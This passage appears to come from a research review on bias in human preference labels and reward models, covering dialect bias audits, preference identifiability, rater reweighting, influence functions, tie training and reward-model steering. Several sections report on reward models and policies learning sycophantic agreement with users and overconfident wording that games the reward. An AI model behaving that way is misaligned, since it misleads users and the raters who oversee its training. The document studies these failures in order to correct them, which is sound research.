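The 50 percent for neutrality in AlpacaEval comes from about 14 comparisons, so it means very little. The difference between the other two datasets is more interesting, since a habit that hurts an answer on Chatbot Arena seems to help it in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues caution that they cannot show raters followed any of these principles. Several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well.

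Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the answers instead of from proposed reasons. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with about four features out of a possible 32. A language model names each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which it is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

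Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. Some of the features would be hard to anticipate. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were for harmful material. Reddit users favored informal language, while PRISM participants disliked it. This method found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as that of Findeis and colleagues, including important ones theirs missed, such as the dislike of refusals.

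A regression like this can mislead badly. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters seem to have been rejecting answers that wandered off topic. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left or center. A matched pair could test this by adding the same remark about sustainability to answers where it is relevant and to answers where it isn't.

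Even so, the raters' reason may not affect what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn to penalize a feature that merely accompanies bad answers. It might then give answers lower scores for discussing sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

Movva and colleagues also estimated how much raters differed from one another. Most raters in Community Alignment disliked answers in plain paragraphs and preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18 percent had the opposite preference. This estimate required only the overall spread of preferences, not an exact figure for each rater. Fitting a separate preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, only slightly improved predictions of that person's other choices. A developer could use the same approach to find out whether a 53 percent preference for standard English comes from a slight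 lean in almost everyone or a strong one in a few people.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives a preference model information about which explanations for a choice are plausible. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked the smaller classes, not Brown's earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and movies (449 people), a preference model limited to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one limited to random dimensions. Letting people correct what the model had inferred about them could improve the predictions further.

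This strength may be a weakness in an audit of bias, however, because a language model that suggests sensible reasons for a choice is unlikely to suggest the influences the auditor is looking for, such as "it was on the right" or "it didn't sound Black". Also, when Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to language models' answers, the 15 named dimensions covered only about 6 percent of the variation between them.

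No method of this kind can find a bias involving a feature that hardly varies in the data. If nearly every answer in a dataset is in standard English, its labels contain almost no information about how raters would treat African American English. Mire and colleagues found that the dialect was underrepresented in preference datasets. To measure this bias, a developer would have to write the missing answers and have raters judge them. For features that do vary, she can use automatic discovery to list possible biases and then test the most worrying ones with matched pairs.

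### Bias that does not come from raters

Auditing a reward model is faster than auditing people, because the model can score thousands of matched pairs in minutes. But a bias in the reward model may not have come from the labels. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, and some of that model's biases remain after training on preference labels.

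*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built from two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One developer had trained two such reward models, one from each family, on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built from Llama ranked words about achievement higher than those built from Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The original language models differed in the same way before any training on preference labels. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly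 durable.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the labels matter too by keeping the language model the same and changing the data. They took a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list in 51 percent of matched pairs. That figure rose to 77.5 percent when they added a small set of examples, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, in which the answer with a list always won. For bold text, the same proportion of biased examples raised the rate from 57.5 to 88 percent. The reward model that chose bold text 57.5 percent of the time had seen none in its preference data, so the lean could have come from the original language model. The lean may be small, since the margin of error with 200 pairs is about 7 points.

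A developer who finds that a reward model favors standard English should therefore give the same matched pairs to the raters. If the raters choose each version about equally often in a large enough sample, retraining or replacing them is unlikely to help. If they favor standard English about as much as the reward model does, the labels are a likely source of the bias, though the original language model may have had the same bias. The developer can check by training a second reward model from the same language model, using labels in which neither dialect wins more often, and comparing the two reward models on the matched pairs.

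## Telling a bias from a value

A matched-pair audit can show that dialect changes raters' choices, but calling the change a bias assumes that dialect should not affect those choices. Raters who think a machine should not speak African American English would reject that assumption, and collecting more labels will not settle who is right.

### Why the labels fit both readings

In the audit's formula, an answer's total score is r + bz, where r is its quality, b is the effect of dialect, and z is 1 for standard English and 0 for African American English. Suppose the developer takes some amount c out of the bias term and adds it to the quality of every standard-English answer:

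r′ = r + cz

b′ = b − c

The new total is r + cz + (b − c)z, which is r + bz again. Every answer keeps its score, so every predicted choice stays the same. For a matched pair with a total effect of 0.12, two possible readings are:

| Reading | Quality, standard English | Quality, African American English | Bias term | Standard English wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect is a bias | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 53% |
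| Dialect is part of quality | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 53% |

Any other split fits equally well. Raters might even think the dialect version is better by 0.38 but have a prejudice of 0.50 against it.

The readings lead to different models because the developer wants to train on quality and discard the bias. On the first reading standard English earns no extra reward, and on the second it earns the full 0.12, which the last stage of training could amplify. More labels make the estimate of the total more precise but don't show how it divides between quality and bias. Each possible label has the same probability under both readings, so a developer who thought one reading twice as likely as the other before collecting a million labels should still think so afterwards. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions.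 Unlike a physicist, who can use either theory, the developer has to choose a reading.

Raters' choices can also depend on what they believe about the model. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car will prefer the short road, and one who doesn't will prefer the long one, though both want it to arrive safely. In the paper's experiment, changing participants' beliefs about what the agent could do changed their preferences. A rater might similarly choose the standard-English answer because she expects the model to make mistakes in the dialect later.

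### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a far more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together these determine her policy, which is what she would do in every situation. They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

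An observer who knew what a rater would choose in every possible comparison therefore still couldn't rule out any account of what she wants. If an AI guesses and acts on her behalf, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and they find that some of the shortest are absurd:

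- The rater wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that produces her choices.
- She wants to make exactly the choices she makes, and never errs.
- She wants to avoid exactly the choices she makes, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a program that reproduces the rater's choices and a few extra lines. Any explanation has to reproduce those choices, so none can be much shorter. Developers assume something close to the explanation in which she never errs when they train an ordinary reward model, which has no bias term and treats everything that sways raters as quality. A preference for simplicity would favor leaving the bias term out.

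The weakest step is the claim that a sensible explanation, one that people would accept, is longer than these. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it informally. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Critics can reply that human behavior is complicated, so the shortest program that produces it may also be complicated, and may be the sensible explanation. They can add that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe.

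Even if the critics are right, simplicity does little to distinguish a set of wants from its opposite. Someone who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. The second description only reverses the wants and the skill, which makes it slightly longer than the first. Simplicity can therefore favor the first only by a small, fixed amount, and more observations don't increase it.

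### Adding assumptions or other evidence

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) says the result is no reason for radical skepticism. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not get from watching behavior. A developer could supply some of these assumptions by labeling examples of biases and preferences. Armstrong hopes that a few examples might let an algorithm make sense of everything people have written about psychology. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which biases and preferences are so entangled that the algorithm misclassifies anything far from its examples.

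Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either she is close to rational or the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by using a neural network to imitate planning.

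A developer could apply the same idea to labels by estimating b on comparisons in which facts determine the better answer, then subtracting it elsewhere. This works only if dialect has the same effect in both kinds of comparison, and Shah and colleagues think people's biases probably differ between tasks. An imperfect assumption may still be useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

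Experiments can sometimes provide the missing evidence. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only her picks. If she mistakes a fifth of failures for successes, an option that succeeds half the time will seem to her to succeed 60 percent of the time, and she will act exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed that often. If she instead has confirmation bias, and so discounts failures of options she already trusts, the observer can expose the bias by making a trusted option fail repeatedly, because she will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given it up.

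Biechy and colleagues show that this test can fail when the bias is constant and doesn't depend on what the user believes. A steady dislike of a dialect seems closer to that case. The test also relies on knowing that the user wants to avoid failures, and we can't as easily assume that the user wants to avoid slang.

Another approach is to look at how a person reached a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she would win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he would win. An observer who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which explanation was right. Developers can't read raters' reasoning this way, and raters' written explanations are unreliable.

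### Who can say what should count

A developer can supply the missing assumption by declaring that a feature must not matter. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what can then be inferred, using an example in which 40 percent of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. If the default doesn't change what anyone wants and only ever pulls people toward itself, then 40 percent share their data under either default, 35 percent refuse under either, and 25 percent follow the default. Among those who choose consistently, 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, want to share. Among all customers, between 40 and 65 percent want to.

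The rule works well for features that nobody thinks should count, such as an answer's position on the screen, but it fails when the feature is part of what people want. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not making a mistake. The method also misses errors that people make under every condition. The developer writes the rule, so a rater who thinks dialect should count has no say.

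*The Dialect Tax* (2026) applied such a rule to reward models by testing whether the average score gap between paired texts in the two dialects was zero. Most of the models failed and two passed. But every model favored one dialect on some kinds of task and the other dialect on others, so opposite effects can cancel out and leave an average near zero. A developer who adopts the rule should apply it to each kind of task separately.

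Raters could say which influences on their judgments they endorse on reflection, and the rest could be treated as biases. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, and noted that the two often differ in the case of racial bias. This method would identify the bias of a rater who marks slang down and wishes he didn't, but it would miss a prejudice he defends or an influence he refuses to believe he is under.

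Reflection may not produce a single answer either. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Even if the gap is irrational, it doesn't show which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to recover a person's "true" preferences imagine a perfectly rational agent trapped inside her, which is bad psychology. A rater might say that dialect should not affect a judgment of accuracy, and also that a machine should not imitate Black speech. Her considered view would then depend on which question she was asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes people's judgments of their own values, and that argument can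 change their minds about what is rational.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* finds that economists differ mainly over whether a person's real preferences must be the same in every context or whether the person is the authority on them. A developer faces much the same choice between using a rule about what should be irrelevant to a rating and relying on raters' own views.

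### Experts and written policies

Fact-checkers can settle which of two answers about the number of rings is correct, and experts can settle many harder questions. Their judgment is less decisive when an answer has several merits. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analyzed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians, who also scored answers for qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The model the clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18 percent of ratings, compared with 7 percent for the second-to-last model, though the comparison is rough because the models did not all answer the same questions. "Surface" features explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety and accuracy did, but those features included how clear and complete the clinicians found an answer, which many patients would count as quality.

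When a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the preference in their adjusted ranking, treating the scores as more trustworthy than the choice. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in law. A language model wrote answers at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, and practicing lawyers both compared the answers and scored them against detailed checklists. The comparisons matched the intended order 67 percent of the time and the checklist scores 54 percent. The results don't necessarily conflict, since a lawyer may recognize a well-judged memo that scores poorly on a checklist, while a doctor may prefer a well-written answer that would harm a patient. But expertise alone doesn't determine which of an expert's two judgments to believe, and the result depends heavily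 on who picks the experts and writes the scoring scheme.

A publicly set policy could settle questions that facts can't, such as whether a model should answer in the user's dialect. A legislature, a regulator or a panel of citizens might write it, and people outside the company could read it and object. Raters would then all apply the same policy, and a label that broke it would be an error whatever the rater's values. But raters can interpret a policy's general words differently, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that definitions don't remove this problem, because raters interpret those differently too. A fair procedure can also produce an unfair rule, for instance if most people vote for a policy that treats a minority's speech as unprofessional.

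### Length, confidence and agreement

Length is hard to treat as simply irrelevant because extra length is sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On questions where raters favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a narrower rule that length must not change the score when answers are equally correct. The rule is meant to keep a reward model from preferring a wrong answer to a right one just because it is wordier. The researchers tested this on grade-school math problems, where a correct answer can be a single number or several hundred words. Questions without a correct answer are harder, and the developer may have to ask users how much they want to read.

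Confident wording is useful to a rater when it is a sign of accuracy. If confident answers are right 70 percent of the time and hesitant ones 50 percent, a rater who cannot check the facts does better by choosing the confident one. But if training rewards confidence itself, the model may learn to sound sure whether or not it is right, and choosing the confident answer then misleads the rater. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare models' answers, says that a liking for long or confident answers is hard to separate from genuine preference. A developer can partly separate them by writing confident and hesitant versions of both true and false claims, then checking whether raters prefer the confident version even when the claim is false.

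Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user is easiest to identify as a bias when the user is wrong about a fact, because the correcting answer is better by almost any standard. On a contested political question, there may be no fact to check. A developer could still test for the preference by reversing the user's stated opinion and leaving both answers unchanged. If the raters' choices also reverse, they are responding to agreement. That result wouldn't settle whether they should, because someone who asks for help arguing her side of a debate wants a different answer from someone who asks which side is right.

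### Prejudice or fit to the audience

A rater who picks the standard-English answer may be prejudiced against the dialect, or may think that standard English suits the person who asked. The developer can learn something by varying the dialect of the question as well as the answers. Here are two invented pools of raters, with the percentage of matched pairs in which they choose standard English:

| User writes in | Pool A | Pool B |
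|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 53% | 60% |
| African American English | 53% | 46% |

Raters in both pools choose the standard English response 53 percent of the time on average. Raters in pool A ignore how the user writes, so matching the user's dialect cannot explain their choices. Raters in pool B mostly favor the user's own dialect, but more strongly when the user writes standard English than when the user writes African American English. In log-odds, their preference for standard English is 0.41 with users who write it and −0.16 with users who write African American English. Matching accounts for 0.28 in each direction, which leaves a preference of 0.12 for standard English, the same as in pool A.

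The remaining 0.12 could reflect prejudice, or the view that a machine imitating Black speech is mocking it, which Black raters may be especially likely to hold. An irrelevance rule would remove it in either case. Raters who find the imitation mocking would stand by their ratings on reflection, and a fact-check has no bearing on their objection. An irrelevance rule is easy to defend when raters are supposed to judge only accuracy, but if they are deciding how a model should talk to people, speakers of the dialect have a strong claim to decide, and they may disagree among themselves.

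Leaving the whole effect in the labels can also do harm. Mire and colleagues argue that reward models biased against African American English harm its speakers by treating their language as inferior and by giving them worse service.

### When raters disagree about offense

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two versions of an answer, and version A contains a passage that version B lacks. 900 of the raters come from one culture and choose A 60 percent of the time. The other 100 come from another culture and choose A 10 percent of the time, so the overall rate is 55 percent.

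If the passage is a joke about the smaller group's religion, members of that group probably understand the insult best. A developer who treats their low rate of choosing A as a bias and adjusts it to match the majority's will raise the overall rate to 60 percent and remove the only clear objection to the joke. A wins even without the adjustment because the majority outvotes the smaller group.

Suppose instead that the passage mentions a same-sex couple, and the smaller group objects to any mention of gay people. The labels are the same as before, but the same adjustment now removes what many people would call a prejudice. Leaving the labels alone lowers the reward for mentioning the couple. If the objectors were the larger group, their view would prevail, and training could spread it to every user.

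Before deciding between these views, the developer should check that the raters are answering the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who seem to disagree about values may only be reading a word differently. One group may take "offensive" to mean "offensive to me", while the other takes it to mean "likely to offend someone". Clearer instructions would resolve that disagreement, but building a separate model for each group would preserve the misunderstanding.

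If the groups still disagree, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement, and so does adjusting the ratings to make them equal. The developer can report both groups' rates and ask people from each group for their reasons. "This mocks a ritual we perform for the dead" and "people like that should not appear in stories" are different kinds of objection, although they produce the same labels. Someone then has to decide which objections a model should respect, and the people whom a mistake would harm have a good claim to take part in that decision.

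## Correcting the labels and the reward model

Once someone has decided that a feature of an answer should not affect its rating, a developer can try to remove the feature's effect without changing any rater's mind. She can do this before the raters see the answers, when she combines their labels, or while she trains the reward model. Psychologists learned to check whether an intervention changed people's behavior as well as their test scores, and whether the change lasted. A correction to human feedback should likewise change what the finished language model writes, and its effect has to survive later training. Ideally, it would also correct biases that nobody thought to list.

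### Hiding the feature

To keep raters from favoring a dialect, a developer could have a language model rewrite every answer in standard English, show raters only the rewrites, and use their labels to train the reward model on the original texts. In the audit's formula, z is then the same for both answers the rater compares, so the bias term drops out. Developers could treat formatting the same way. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes RM-Bench, a test of reward models for which a language model turned detailed, formatted answers into plain text and into short versions.

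A rewrite meant to change one feature of an answer can change others too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the opening of a movie review, it also corrected the spelling. A rater who sees such a rewrite is judging a better answer than the one the reward model will train on.

Developers cannot hide a feature that is part of the content. If an answer agrees with a user's false belief, removing the agreement produces a different answer. If a user asks for a poem in African American English, a version in standard English does not meet the request. Length is a mixed case because developers can cut padding but not the sentences that contain the explanation.

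Hiding also doesn't reduce a bias that comes from the original language model, which may be the source of the slight preference for bold text in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Weighting the raters

A developer could instead show raters everything and weight their labels differently. She could give less weight to raters who favor one dialect in matched pairs, but it takes about 2,200 comparisons to detect that one person chooses that dialect 53 percent of the time rather than 50. If every rater has the same 53 percent preference, reweighting won't change the average.

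Dawid and Skene published a more sophisticated method in 1979, for items that several people have labeled. It treats the labels as noisy observations of a hidden truth and describes each rater by their error rates, as *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) explains. Nobody has to know the truth in advance. The method works as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice on each item as a provisional truth.
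2. Calculate each rater's error rates against it, separately for each possible true answer.
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge which answer is more accurate in ten pairs. Each pair has one answer in standard English and one in African American English. Fair raters are always right, and biased raters choose standard English when the other answer is only slightly better:

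| Pairs | More accurate answer | Fair raters choose | Biased raters choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Standard English | Standard English | Standard English |
| 3 | African American English, clearly | African American English | African American English |
| 2 | African American English, slightly | African American English | Standard English |

If four raters are fair and one is biased, the majority is right about all ten pairs. The method finds that the biased rater makes no mistakes when the standard English answer is better but is wrong in two of the five pairs (40 percent) where the African American English answer is better, which gives both the direction and the size of her bias. She is 2.5 times as likely (100/40) to vote for the standard English answer when it is better as when it is worse, so that vote is weak evidence. Her vote for the African American English answer is strong evidence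 because she has never chosen it wrongly.

Now suppose four raters are biased and one is fair. The majority chooses standard English in seven pairs, including the two it gets wrong. The method provisionally treats these choices as correct, so the biased raters look perfect, while the fair rater seems to be wrong in two of seven pairs, or 29 percent, and his votes get less weight. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because one unreliable rater is a simpler explanation of the votes than four raters who all make the same mistakes. The method normally assumes that raters err independently, and a shared bias violates that assumption.

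Later versions relax this assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) lists extensions that allow for difficult items, groups of similar raters and raters whose behavior is correlated. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Liu, Thekinen and colleagues found that raters from the same demographic group tend to share biases, and built a model to estimate them. Such a model can show that two groups judge differently, but deciding which group is wrong requires a further assumption. The model also cannot detect a bias that every group has.

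Evidence from outside the votes can resolve the deadlock. In the example, fact-checking the two disputed pairs would be enough to clear the fair rater. For photographs, Chen and Joo (2021) used facial muscle movements as outside evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*. Earlier studies had shown that people see women's faces as happier than men's even when the smiles are equally intense, so Chen and Joo compared "happy" labels for men and women with the same muscle movements, such as raised cheeks and lip corners. Their software detected these movements about equally well in both sexes. Datasets of photographs from the web often contained a significant gender bias. Chen and Joo then trained a classifier to treat faces with similar muscle movements similarly, which removed more of the bias than existing methods did. Developers can make a comparable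 check when facts decide which answer is better, but not when raters are judging tone.

### Finding suspect labels

With a small set of trusted comparisons, a developer can look for the labels that do the most harm. An influence function estimates how the reward model's errors on the trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L(trusted set)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(label)

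The two gradients, marked ∇, describe how the loss (a measure of error) on the trusted set and on the single label changes with the model's parameters. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains those parameters. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer answers, and used a trusted set in which the better answers were short. The method ranked a biased label as more suspicious than an unbiased one in about 80 percent of random pairings. The figure was 71 percent when they planted labels favoring flattery and agreement. Other statistical methods reached about 60 percent.

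They also applied the method to the dataset's original labels, using the trusted set of short answers, and had people review the results:

| Reviewers' verdict | 100 most suspicious labels | 100 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Correct | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The flagged labels were wrong 3.6 times as often as random ones, but a developer who automatically reversed all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong. The method is better suited to choosing which labels people should recheck. Those people need to be free of the bias, or they will approve the labels it produced. The survey also does not show that a preference for length caused all 47 errors.

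Min and colleagues found that 50 trusted comparisons could be enough, but only if they resembled the training data. With a trusted set from a different dataset, the 80 percent figure fell to 62 percent. A developer searching for dialect bias would need trusted comparisons in which the better answer is in African American English, and existing datasets contain few of them.

Wang and colleagues used a related method to give every label a new weight instead of flagging the worst. They estimated how much each of the training comparisons affected a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, then calculated weights that should make it less dependent on length and formatting. After retraining with these weights, its accuracy changed as follows:

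| Comparisons in RM-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The original model did worse than chance when style pointed to the wrong answer. The correction raised its accuracy in those cases by 14.2 points, but lowered it by 14.0 points where style had been a helpful clue. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed both effects. The weights were designed to change results on RM-Bench, so a separate benchmark is a better check for damage elsewhere. Accuracy on that benchmark fell by 1.4 points.

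The correction also made the model much worse at judging answers to questions that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training comparisons. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each type of question, raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on the separate benchmark by 4.3 points.

### Adding examples that break the link

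Developers can also leave the old labels alone and add new ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this approach on the five features from its human audit. It first measured how often four reward models disagreed with most human judges on matched pairs. The average across the five features was 39.4 percent, with rates of about 15 percent for lists and over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness.

To correct the reward models, the researchers looked for training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it, for example by filling the answer with jargon. They then paired the rewritten answer with the original winner, so that only the losing answer had the feature. They trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

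Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but the results varied a lot by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattering agreement | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

The researchers also compared how often models and people chose the version with the feature. The average gap fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

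Disagreement fell much less than the gap because the gap compares only how often models and people choose a feature overall, while disagreement compares their choices on each pair. If a model and a group of people each choose the flattering version half the time, but on unrelated pairs, the gap is zero and they still disagree on half of the pairs. The correction mostly fixed how often the models chose a feature, and was less successful at teaching them when people like it. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise, since only three people judged each pair.

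The corrections for flattery and lists made matters worse because the reward models had little excess preference for either. Before the correction, they chose lists about as often as people did and flattery somewhat less often. Training them to associate these features with losing answers made them choose both too rarely.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, one in standard English and one in African American English, and standard English wins 530 of them. If the developer adds 60 examples in which standard English loses, it wins 530 out of 1,060, or half. If she adds 120, it wins only 47 percent, and the reward model learns a bias toward African American English. She has to know the size of the original bias to choose the right number.

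Adding ties avoids this problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes ties made of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature, with each version winning half the time. If the developer adds 1,000 ties to the 1,000 pairs above, standard English wins 51.5 percent of the total, and its fitted score advantage falls from 0.12 to 0.06. With 9,000 ties the advantage falls to about 0.01, and it never drops below zero, however many she adds.

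Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also explain that a model may rely on an irrelevant feature even if raters ignore it, because the feature happens to be more common in winning answers or correlates with real quality. If the standard-English answers in a dataset are more accurate on average, a reward model that detects accuracy poorly may score answers partly by dialect. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove this pattern. In their experiments with language models, ties reduced the reliance without lowering accuracy on data like the training data.

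A tie changes nothing if the model already gives both versions the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) report in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie's push on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the two scores. Other things being equal, a tie with a difference of 2 pushes about 13 times as hard as one with a difference of 0.12. In their experiments, using the ties with the largest differences worked about as well as using a larger number of random ties.

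Someone still has to judge that the two answers in a tie are equally good. In the discussion of the blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a coauthor agreed that the method is limited by the standard used to make that judgment. If the people who check the ties think a slightly worse answer in standard English is as good as the other answer, training on those ties will preserve that bias.

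### Subtracting the effect

If a developer knows how much a feature adds to an answer's score, she can subtract it. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the basic formula:

corrected score = score − g × feature

Here g is the estimated effect of the feature on the score. In the dialect example, the developer would subtract 0.12 from the score of every standard-English answer. This takes little effort and needs no new labels, but the deduction is the same whether or not dialect affected a given answer's score.

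A subtler correction changes the reward model's internal activity. *One Bias After Another* gave reward models a short and a wordy correct answer to each of a set of math questions, and recorded the models' internal activity on each answer as a list of numbers. The average difference between the lists for wordy and short answers is a direction that represents wordiness. It then removed that direction from the model's activity on every new answer before the model computed a score.

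Removing the direction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in one older reward model. Developers had trained several newer models on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and these models gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy. Removing the direction also reduced this overcorrection.

The method also made the models penalize hedging less. Before the correction, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The corrected models still scored direct answers higher on the questions they could judge correctly. With the corrections for length, hedging and answer position combined, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

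Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24 and 63 percent of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, apparently because a reward model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

Two other methods correct an existing reward model without retraining it. *SteerRM* (2026) adjusts internal features linked to style. Wang and colleagues report that in its main tests it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hardest comparisons by up to 10.3 points, but lost 5.5 points on comparisons where style was a helpful clue. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) improved accuracy on comparisons in which the better answer was shorter or had fewer exclamation marks,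 without lowering accuracy overall. Most research has dealt with features like these. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had few existing methods to compare with its correction for sycophancy, because most targeted length.

### From a better score to a better model

A corrected reward model can pass every test and still produce a worse language model. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a small Llama model to write answers that a reward model scored highly, but subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident. The model got fewer trivia questions right when it had to write out the answer, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels when the same training was run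 without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

Training still rewarded the language model for high scores, and the penalty had made confident wording a better way to earn them than length. A developer who tested the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers might not notice this if the set contained few of the short, overconfident answers that training may produce.

The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To tell the difference, a developer has to train a language model against the corrected reward, or at least select the highest-scoring of many answers from the model, and then examine the resulting answers. She also has to track other features, such as confidence and agreement with the user.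 The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success.

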